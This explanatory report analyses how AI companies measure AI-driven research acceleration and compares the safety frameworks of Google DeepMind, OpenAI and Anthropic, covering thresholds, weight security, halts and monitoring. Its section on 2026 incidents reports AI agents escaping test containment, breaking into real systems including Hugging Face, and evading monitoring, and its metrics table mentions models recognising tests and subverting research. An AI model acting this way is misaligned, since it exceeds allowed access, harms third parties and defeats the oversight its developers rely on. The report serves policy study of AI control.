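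A simpler version is the *capital share*, which is spending on computing power as a percentage of all research spending. A company that spends $300 million on computing and $100 million on staff and everything else has a capital share of 75%. If it raises the computing budget to $900 million, the share rises to 90%. The increase might be because agents now do work that new hires would have done, or because the company has paid for a larger training run.

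### The slope of a capability index

Companies and outsiders increasingly track the speed of AI progress itself, which none of the measures so far captures, with an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so that doing well on a hard benchmark counts for more. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch can add harder benchmarks as models reach the top of the old ones, so the index stays useful for longer than any single benchmark.

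A company can calculate an acceleration factor by plotting its best model's score over time and dividing one slope by another. If the score starts at 100 and reaches 106, 118, 130 and 148 at the end of each of the next four years, the yearly gains are 6, 12, 12 and 18 points. The current rate is 18 points a year, and the factor depends on which baseline rate the company divides it by.

| Earlier period | Average gain per year | Acceleration factor |
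|---|---|---|
| Year 1 only | 6 points | 18 ÷ 6 = 3 |
| Years 1 to 3 | 10 points | 18 ÷ 10 = 1.8 |
| Years 2 and 3 | 12 points | 18 ÷ 12 = 1.5 |

The same five scores can put the company well past a threshold of 2 or well short of it, depending on the past period chosen for comparison. Anthropic's current policy narrows that choice by comparing progress with the fastest past rate over at least three model generations. If years 2 and 3 included three generations, the result here would be 1.5.

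The period used to measure recent progress matters just as much. Suppose the whole 18-point gain came from one model released in the last six months. Measured over those six months, progress is 36 points a year, or 3.6 times the rate in the first three years. If no better model appears in the next six months, the same method will give a rate of zero for that period.

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It built its own version of the index, split the trend at an earlier model, and divided the slope after the split by the slope before it. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 depending on where Anthropic put the split. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain.

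Anthropic nevertheless concluded that it was "well short of" a sustained doubling of progress due to AI. This can be consistent with a slope ratio above 2, because the ratio doesn't show what caused the acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have been an unusually large model, in which case the jump came from extra computing power and might not last. It also raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its own benchmarks. Anthropic needed evidence from outside the index to reject automation as the main cause, and it concluded in the system card that AI was mostly speeding up engineering and had done less for research judgement.

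Epoch AI's figures are similarly sensitive to dates. An earlier analysis put the change of pace in April 2024 and found a 90% acceleration. The latest one separates out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It finds that they have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, about 2.3 times as fast as the 6 points a year for models without reasoning. It also leaves out models from before 2023, which the earlier analysis included.

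Whichever figure is right, agents probably did not cause that acceleration, because they still wrote very little of Anthropic's code when it began. The better explanation is that companies had learned to train models by letting them practise on problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

Another weakness is that a rise from 150 to 160 need not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 130 to 140, because the size of a point depends on how Epoch fits the scale. The overall score also hides differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software alone, which matters more for automating research, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

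### Productivity, research output and AI progress

Much of the disagreement over speed-ups comes from mixing up three quantities. *Researcher productivity* is how much useful research a person gets done in a day. *Research output* is how much research the whole company gets done, which also depends on the computing power available for experiments. *AI progress* is how fast the models improve. It depends on research output, how hard the remaining problems are, and how much computing power goes into training.

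In February 2026, the median answer in Anthropic's survey was a doubling of productivity. That same month, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%, though both figures could be right.

Kwa starts from merged code and works towards productivity. If Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code, how much more research does each of them do? In the simplest model, research needs both code and other work, such as thinking and writing, and the gain in productivity is

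*U* = *M*^*β*

where *M* is the multiple of code and *β* is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets *β* at a half and assumes that AI gives no help with the other work. Productivity then rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.83 times.

This model makes a strong assumption about how far code can replace other work, so Kwa varies it. If code is of little use without more thinking to go with it, researchers would spend less time coding, and could produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding about 23 times as fast. They would have much more time for thinking, and productivity would rise by a factor of 2.75. If code can replace much of the thinking, researchers would spend 83% of their time coding, and AI would have to make coding only 4.8 times as fast to produce the same amount of code. Productivity would then rise by a factor of 2.91. The two results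 are so close partly by luck, because the effect of the assumption almost cancels out when the multiple of code is near *e*² (about 7.39), and the multiple here is 8.

If AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, the estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

The estimate is weakest in its inputs. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, the central figure from METR's trial, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times and the estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. The share of work that is coding matters at least as much. In the simple formula, a share of one third gives a gain of 2, the cube root of 8. With both the longer code and the smaller share, the gain is only about 1.6. But AI surely helps with some work besides coding, and if it makes that work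 1.3 times as fast, the original 2.83 becomes 3.22. A gain above two is therefore more likely than not, but the eightfold figure does not establish it. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by publishing how its researchers divide their time and how much longer AI-written code is.

To convert productivity into research output, Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which output grows with productivity to the power 0.55 and with computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays constant, multiplying productivity by 2.83 multiplies output by 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. To double output, productivity would have to rise to about 3.5 times its original level, which Kwa thinks would require AI to automate more than 90% of coding.

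Kwa treats this output figure as the one to compare with Anthropic's threshold, but it arguably needs a further adjustment, because faster research speeds up only the gains from better methods. In the earlier example of a normal year, a company's models gained a factor of 3 from more computing power and another factor of 3 from better methods. If methods improve 1.77 times as fast, they contribute a factor of 3^1.77, or about 7. With the factor of 3 from computing power, the total gain is 21 instead of 9, which is an acceleration factor of about 1.4.

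On these assumptions, an eightfold increase in code means 2.8 times the productivity, 1.8 times the research output and 1.4 times the rate of AI progress. Doubling productivity would speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.23, not far above Amodei's guess. For AI progress to double, each researcher would have to be more than seven times as productive. The even split between computing power and methods is invented. The true factor would be higher if methods matter more, and lower if each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

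Kwa does not find a low estimate of AI's contribution reassuring, because companies are also adding computing power, which raises research output without counting as automation. Kwa estimates that computing power is growing threefold a year. If it grew eightfold over two years while productivity reached 3.5 times its old level, research would be about five times as fast by the time AI alone accounted for a doubling.

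### Company trends and outside trends

Google expects to be the most determined user of its own models for AI research, so it treats its own research progress as evidence of what a model can do. By this reasoning, a model that has not sped up Google's research probably could not do much for anyone else's. The argument holds only if Google's staff already give the model as much work as it can handle. A cautious team, or one short of computing power, could see little acceleration from a very capable model. Google also uses tests of research ability, which are the better guide when staff underuse the model.

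Outsiders cannot see a company's internal progress, but they can test its released models. For a while, the results of these tests differed from the companies' own figures. IFP reports that Anthropic's benchmarking put its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trend line, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. On Epoch's index, Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on June 9, within a point of the straight line Epoch AI had fitted to reasoning models since 2024. At the start of September, no model had beaten that score, and the line had reached 165.

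The gap may be partly due to the indexes including different tasks. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch's. Todd would watch Anthropic's index more closely because coding agents matter more for a feedback loop. That is reasonable, but it means relying on a number that the company calculates about itself. METR, which has had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in October that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, according to Globaia.

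A straight line through August is also weaker evidence against acceleration than it looks, because agents may have offset a slowdown that would otherwise have happened.

Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 174 on Epoch's index, a record and more than the earlier trend predicted, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. The trend line fitted in September predicted about 168 for early November, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2's score is at the top of that range, and the line would not have reached it until about April 2027.

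This is the best outside evidence so far of a recent speed-up, but it comes from only one model. Epoch also changed how it calculates the index on November 4, so the new score and the old line may not be on quite the same scale. Even before that change, scores could differ between publications. Lee's analysis put Fable 5.1 at 164, while *The Epoch Brief* of October 23 (Mantell and Stewart 2026) put it at 166, a difference equal to nearly two months of progress on Epoch's trend. If the next few record-setting models are also well above the old line, the case for a faster trend will be much stronger, though the cause will still be uncertain.

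### Fourteen proposed metrics

Chan and colleagues do not expect a single metric to be enough to answer these questions. Their 14 metrics also cover whether people can still check what the agents do, which the speed measures leave out. The table gives their ratings of how feasible each metric is and how commercially or politically sensitive the results would be.

| What the company would report | Feasibility | Sensitivity | How it could mislead |
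|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research benchmarks | High | Low | Models saturate the tests, and real research is messier |
| Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate | Depends on who takes part and which tasks they get |
| Share of staged sabotage attempts that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Models might not attempt the same things unprompted |
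| Rates of misaligned behaviour in tests | High | Low to moderate | Models may recognise the test |
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Automation is only one possible cause |
| Speed-ups that staff report, by type of task | High | Low | People misjudge their own speed |
| How far AI shaped high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Staff may understate AI's role |
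| How researchers divide their time, from tracking software | Moderate | Low to moderate | Misses thinking away from the screen |
| Share of AI-produced work with defects, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Counts only the defects that somebody finds |
| Number and severity of attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Misses the attempts that succeed in staying hidden |
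| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Funding and strategy also affect hiring |
| Split of computing power between activities | Moderate to high | High | Customer demand changes the split |
| Computing as a share of research spending | High | Moderate | Larger training runs raise it too |
| List of actions AI may take, and who must approve them | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the list |

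Only benchmarks and staff surveys are rated low in sensitivity. Companies already publish both, but these measures are also among the easiest to misread. Outsiders would learn more from how companies split their computing power and what role AI plays in major decisions, but companies have the strongest reasons to keep that information private. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting systems and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals.

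Several of the metrics are much more useful in pairs. AI's growing role in decisions about training runs may be fine if its work is getting more reliable, but if defects in its work are also increasing, the company has a problem that neither metric would show alone. A company could also compare how much AI speeds up its safety researchers with how much it speeds up the staff who train new models. If capabilities research speeds up more than safety research, the company will have less time to make each model safe.

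Most of the metrics record automation that has already happened. This is a weakness because a small further increase in automation can greatly increase the speed of research. If people still do 2% of the research at the old speed, they can limit the overall speed-up to about 50 times. Automating half of that work raises the limit to about 100 times, but increases the agents' share of the work only from 98% to 99%, a change that most surveys and time logs would not detect.

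## What the frameworks require once a threshold is reached

Of the three main companies, only OpenAI has a rule that calls outright for a halt when a model reaches a research automation threshold, and only at the upper threshold, Critical. Google DeepMind allows training to continue if the model's weights are secure enough. Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations. In most cases, then, reaching a threshold leads to a written assessment and a decision by senior staff.

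The table shows the steps in that decision, from a test result to permission to continue. The Long-Term Benefit Trust in the last row is an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to its policy.

| Step | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess what the model can do | Critical capability assessment | Capabilities Report | Risk Report |
| Assess the safeguards | Residual risk assessment, plus a safety case at critical levels | Safeguards Report | The same Risk Report |
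| Review the assessment | "The appropriate governance function" | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, and sometimes outsiders |
| Accept the residual risk | The same unnamed function | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Check from above | Unspecified "escalation procedures" | The board can reverse the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the case relies heavily on what rivals do |

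### Google DeepMind: safeguards before use

Suppose Google DeepMind had built the data-filtering agent, and tests suggested it was close to automation level 1, where a model can do all the work of a research team. Once the agent crossed the alert threshold, staff would have to assess how close it was to that level and write a response plan. Most plans will apply new safeguards. But if staff judge that the agent is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, they may raise the alert threshold instead. That is reasonable if the threshold was set too low, but it means that crossing the threshold does not by itself commit the company to new safeguards.

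If the agent reaches the level, staff develop safeguards, test them and write a residual risk assessment. They consider how likely the agent is to get around the safeguards, how much harm would follow, how widely people will use the agent, and how often similar models have misbehaved. Because automation level 1 is a critical level, they must also write a safety case. The governance function then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a later incident undermines the safety case, staff revise it and send any material changes back for review.

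Google's process is lighter at the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, where it carries out periodic residual risk assessments but does not require a safety case. It can also accept the risk without relying on safeguards if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would lead to harm. This is a weak point because a model at this level can get around basic oversight, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of its inclinations.

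Google requires these safeguards before external deployment and before "high-risk internal deployment", but not before further development. High-risk internal deployment means use by employees that could enable severe harm, and Google gives automating AI research as an example. The agent could not start filtering data for the next model until the governance function had approved, but Google could keep training the agent. For misuse thresholds, such as help with biological weapons, Google requires safeguards only before external deployment. The difference makes sense because a research agent can do serious harm without being deployed externally.

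The boundary between development and deployment is less clear than the rule suggests. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking security tests. Google defines internal deployment as release to employees for internal use, so a test or a training run in which a model operates software might not count. Google also says it applies safety measures throughout a model's life, including during training, but it does not require those measures to be adequate before training can continue.

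Google names no office to settle borderline cases, so it is hard to tell who would decide them. A review of the April update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it an improvement overall but finds that the new governance section is thin and that the company still relies on internal judgement.

### How well a company must protect the weights

Security is the only condition that Google applies to further development. Google grades it on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. The scale ranks security by the attackers it should withstand. Level 2 should stop most opportunistic professionals, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 the standard operations of hackers working for the most capable states. Level 5, the highest, should stop the operations that those states treat as their top priority.

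Google recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress. This might include measures to stop anyone from accessing the weights on their own and to prevent data from leaving the company. For a model that can replace a research team, Google recommends level 4, which might also involve isolating the weights and tightening security at data centres. These measures should also make it harder for a model to copy itself out of the company. Google adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of specific controls, so an announcement that it had reached level 3 would not show which controls were in place.

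Google stops at level 3 for acceleration because much of the speed-up comes from tools and ways of working that someone who stole only the weights would not get. That is plausible, but a model that can speed up Google's research could also help the thief rebuild the tools.

Google writes that Level 4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole", because it would be costly and would do little good if only some companies adopted it. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and a thief who needs only one has a 10% chance of stealing either. If the first company cuts its figure to 1%, the thief will try the second instead and still have a 10% chance of success.

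The argument is much weaker for a company that is clearly ahead, because a thief could not get an equivalent model elsewhere. Google does not say what it would do if it reached the threshold first and other companies declined to follow. The recommended security levels are also not binding. Google can accept less if it "otherwise" judges the security adequate, for instance because other companies apply the same security to similar models, or if it decides the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

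OpenAI's framework defines its standard for High as a list of practices and does not use RAND's scale. The practices include multi-factor login, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, security staff on call at all hours, and regular outside audits. An auditor could check most of these easily. But OpenAI does not tie the list to a particular kind of attacker, so a company could follow all of it and still not know whether it could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

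### OpenAI: preparation at High, a halt at Critical

OpenAI first runs automated tests on a new model. Each test has a score, chosen in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, perhaps by outside experts. It considers all the available evidence, so it can decide that a model with a high score has not crossed the threshold.

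If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways severe harm could occur and matches each to a safeguard, with evidence of how well the safeguard works and an estimate of the remaining risk. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes.

The group only advises. The company's leadership appoints its members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decision when one is needed. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides whether to accept the risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a launch by withholding its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision if it learns of it early enough.

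OpenAI's only specific requirement for a model that reaches High in self-improvement is to apply the High security controls. A model that reaches High in computer security also needs safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. It is strange that the entry for self-improvement does not mention misalignment, because a model that works like a strong research engineer will do most of its risky work inside OpenAI.

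The requirement is light partly because High is meant as preparation for Critical. OpenAI also has other routes to stricter safeguards. A model that is High in both AI research and hacking needs the misalignment safeguards because of its hacking ability. If models become able to act alone over long periods, OpenAI lists a separate report on misalignment as a possible response. But a model could be excellent at research and mediocre at hacking, in which case the specific rules for High would require little beyond protecting its weights.

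At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard when it published the framework in April 2025, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It also did not say what counts as further development. The phrase could cover only the model in question, every model at least as capable, or the small experiments researchers would run to design better safeguards.

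Taken literally, the condition for ending the halt would let OpenAI resume once it had *specified* the safeguards, before putting them in place. A separate rule closes most of this gap by requiring a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The sensible reading is that OpenAI must specify the safeguards and put them in place before it continues.

OpenAI had to interpret these rules in August 2026, though for hacking ability rather than self-improvement. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical in computer security, where the same halt clause applies. OpenAI introduced stricter controls and paused the internal activities that did not yet meet them, but it did not stop all work on Astra.

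OpenAI could reconcile this with its framework in two ways. It could argue that failing to rule out a level is different from reaching it, so the duty to halt never began. Or it could argue that by announcing stricter controls it had specified the safeguards it needed. Neither argument is unreasonable, but together they make the duty to halt much narrower than it sounds. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. Neither announcement included a general Critical standard that outsiders could apply to future cases, including those in self-improvement.

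In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, so the new document does not replace these duties.

### Anthropic's required safeguards before 2026

Anthropic used to have the firmest rules of the three. Version 2.2 of its policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, tied each threshold to a set of protections called an AI Safety Level (ASL). A model at the lower research threshold, AI R&D-4, needed the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic also had to write an "affirmative case", much like a safety case, that identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. A model at the upper threshold, AI R&D-5, needed at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to withstand attempts by states to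 steal the model.

ASL-3 security was meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees from stealing model weights. Anthropic expected roughly 5–10% of its staff to work on it. The standard did not cover states that targeted the company specifically, or employees who could get regular access to the weights. Anthropic argued that stronger protection against theft would do little about sabotage, which was its main concern at the AI R&D-4 threshold.

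Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. Under that rule, a result like OpenAI's in August would have counted as a crossing.

Under version 2.2, if ASL-3 protections were not ready, Anthropic could first use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If these were not enough, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which protection was missing. It would also pause training any model of comparable or greater ability until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic thought the stronger steps would rarely be necessary.

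These rules were less complete at the upper threshold. The detailed instructions for pausing covered only ASL-3. For ASL-4, like OpenAI at Critical, Anthropic had committed to safeguards it had not yet specified. It promised to describe them before training or deploying any model that reached the threshold.

### Two lists in place of one

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced this scheme with two lists for each threshold. One contains Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

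Under the recommendations for automated research, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security close to RAND's level 4. The developer should make the same argument about its own employees, including the chief executive, and should show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. It should also consider that much of its evidence may be unreliable, because AI systems may have produced it and may be able to manipulate it.

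Under its own plan for the same threshold, Anthropic will fund ambitious research on security, keep central logs of all critical AI development for AI systems to examine, and test its models' alignment systematically. It also aims to have staff who are better than its paid outside testers at finding ways around its safeguards. It will publish Risk Reports on all this, with external review. The plan does not require level 4 security or include a pause.

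Two documents are supposed to keep Anthropic to its plan. The first is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals against which Anthropic will grade itself. The goals are "not hard commitments", though the company says it will try not to weaken them merely because it is failing to meet them. In April, Anthropic reported that it had met two of them by launching the planned security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. This was necessary because starting a project does not protect model weights.

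The second document is the Risk Report, where Anthropic must discuss whether it has crossed a threshold, whether it is meeting the recommendations for that threshold, and why the benefits of continuing justify the risks. Anthropic must therefore explain itself when it crosses a threshold, whereas version 2.2 required it to have safeguards in place.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision, but the role of the board and the trust above them has changed. Version 2.2 required the two officials to share a decision to deploy with the board and the trust before moving forward, while version 3.4 has them share it promptly after approving the Risk Report. But if the argument for continuing depends largely on the risks that rivals pose anyway, the board and the trust must now explicitly approve the report, which gives both a veto in the situation Anthropic had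 in mind when it rewrote the policy.

### Did Anthropic withdraw a promise?

Anthropic gives two main reasons for the rewrite. The first is that the danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused while the others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. The second is that nobody can yet say in detail which tests or safeguards will be right for much more capable models, and Anthropic had found fixed lists of controls too rigid.

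The second reason is a good argument for flexible safeguards, but not for removing the duty to have them. Only the first reason bears on that duty, because Anthropic could have left open how it would protect its weights from states and still promised not to continue until it had done so.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal essay defending the rewrite, responds to people who may be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". It argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Anthropic did give such a warning in a footnote to version 2.2, where it reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge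 the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

Still, there is a strong case that Anthropic withdrew a promise. It had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, also describes the original policy as committing the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

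The footnote was also a much narrower exception than the new rule. Under version 2.2, the safeguards applied unless Anthropic could identify a reckless rival. Under version 3, Anthropic must delay only if it has good evidence that no rival is close, or that every close rival is careful. An Anthropic that does not know what its rivals are doing would therefore have been constrained under the old policy but is free to proceed under the new one. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and careless ones carry on, had not yet arisen.

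The practical loss is smaller at the lower threshold, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 protections in place and in February published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 that covered much the same ground as an affirmative case. The loss is more serious at the upper threshold, where protection against theft by states was a condition for continuing and is now a recommendation. Anthropic is more candid in the new policy about what it will do under competitive pressure, which has some value, but it is asking the public to rely on its judgement when that judgement will be under the most strain.

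### What happens when rivals do less

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and there is clear evidence that nobody else is close, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similar argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can. If a single competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

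None of these promises requires a delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless or secretive, which may well be the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, and it made clear in version 3.1 of its framework that it remains free to do so.

The promise to match careful competitors is also fragile. Suppose that companies A, B and C all have models above the threshold, and that A and B have excellent safeguards but C does not. The promise applies only if *all* competitors are careful, so C's carelessness releases A from it, and B too if B has made the same promise. Suppose instead that there are only two companies, both have made the promise, and neither has good safeguards. Then neither has to improve until the other does. The promise can help preserve good safeguards once every company has them, but it doesn't require any company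 to adopt them first. It also depends on competitors publishing enough evidence to show that they are careful.

OpenAI does the opposite by default, keeping its safeguards in force unless it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective. These are good conditions, but requiring OpenAI only to stay more protective than the other developer means that the minimum falls if that developer's protection is weaker. For example, if protection were scored out of 100, OpenAI could drop from 80 to 41 when a rival was at 40, provided that it judged the added risk to be small.

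For misuse, Google considers what people could already do with other companies' models. It doesn't list this factor for safeguards on research automation, where it compares itself with other companies only on security.

That distinction is sound. A terrorist or a thief can choose the least protected model, so a careless company undoes much of a careful one's work. A misaligned research agent, however, adds to the risk from everybody else's agents. Suppose two companies each run an independent 10% risk that their agents will cause a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If one company cuts its risk to 1%, the total falls to about 11% (1 − 0.9 × 0.99), even if the other does nothing.

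OpenAI's clause applies to all its tracked categories, including self-improvement, so OpenAI could in principle relax safeguards that would have reduced the total risk whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's argument about losing its place at the frontier applies to research automation as a reason not to stop work, but it is a much weaker reason to monitor agents less closely while work continues.

### Which commitments have a yes-or-no test

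An inspector with full access to a company could check some of these commitments in an afternoon. Others use terms whose meaning the inspector and the company would dispute. Most commitments have some parts that are easy to check and some that are open to interpretation.

| Commitment | What an inspector could answer yes or no | What the company must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: safety case before high-risk internal use at a critical level | Did a safety case exist, and did somebody approve it before use began? | Has the model reached the level, and is the residual risk acceptable? |
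| Google DeepMind: security level 3 or 4 | Very little | Is a lower level "adequate"? |
| OpenAI: security controls at High | Are the listed practices in place? | Would they stop a capable attacker? |
| OpenAI: halt at Critical | Did the training run stop? | Is the model Critical, what counts as development, and which safeguards are enough? |
| Anthropic 2.2: pause without ASL-3 security | Did training of comparable models stop? | Did interim measures give the same assurance? |
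| Anthropic 3.4: Risk Report every three to six months | Did it come out on time? | Do the benefits justify the risks? |
| Anthropic 3.4: approval by board and trust | Did both approve? | Did the comparison with rivals play a "major role"? |
| Anthropic 3.4: delay when alone in the lead | Did work stop? | Is anyone close behind, and is the argument for safety strong? |
| Anthropic 3.4: roadmap goals | Did the company finish the projects it named? | Were the goals ambitious enough? |

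A company could write every document on time, get every signature and still put a dangerous agent to work, because the yes-or-no questions are mostly about procedure, while those about safety are mostly left to judgement. Anthropic's policy includes a roughly annual third-party review, but that review will also cover procedure, not whether the company made the right decisions.

More fixed rules would not necessarily solve this. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some of its tests had also omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step. The delay did no harm, and anyone could have caught it by checking the dates. Omitting the techniques could have made a dangerous model look safe, and only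 someone who examined the tests closely would have noticed. Anthropic judged the risk from both lapses to be minimal and extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushing them.

A better approach is to replace judgements with tests that are set before the results come in. OpenAI partly does this by requiring its staff to choose a measure of effectiveness and a pass mark for each safeguard. The company with the data filter could decide in advance that its reviewers must catch 95 of 100 planted faults. If they caught 92, the safeguard would fail, even if the company was eager to start the next training run. Choosing the 95 would still require judgement, and OpenAI does not specifically promise to publish its pass marks, so outsiders may not learn whether a safeguard met the original mark or whether the company lowered it afterwards.

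## Safeguards on AI agents that do research inside companies

Anthropic and OpenAI now monitor most kinds of work that their best agents do internally. But much of that monitoring began only in August 2026, and some of Anthropic's covers only a tiny sample of the agents' work. Both companies have also restricted what agents can access and tightened their checks on training. Much less is public about Google DeepMind's safeguards.

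In the data filter example, a researcher asks an agent to write the filter, train a small model on the filtered data and, if the results are good, merge the code so that the next main training run uses it. The company could apply safeguards against mistakes or sabotage when it grants the agent access, while the agent works, when the agent submits its code, or when staff test the resulting model.

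### The incidents of 2026

Several of the current controls followed a series of incidents in the summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a security test. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test and that its monitoring failed to flag the agents' actions. The company then tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). In September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training again.

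Anthropic reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, because a test environment run by an outside organisation was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, and to monitor the model in real time. Meta disclosed a similar incident and also blamed a testing company's misconfiguration, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

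Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real people and organisations during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's usual security safeguards were off. On October 1, AISI (2026) published an update on the changes it had made to its test environment and the work that remained.

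These were mostly tests of hacking ability, in which testers remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and the tasks favour persistence in getting around obstacles. An agent writing a data filter would not normally work under those conditions. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary research agent would attack something, but strong evidence that the companies' containment and monitoring had serious gaps. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic found it in a review that began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, cites the three-month delay as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving.

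### What the agent can reach

An agent that filters web pages needs access to those pages, some computing power and somewhere to save its results, but not the weights of the company's best model or the ability to cancel other people's jobs.

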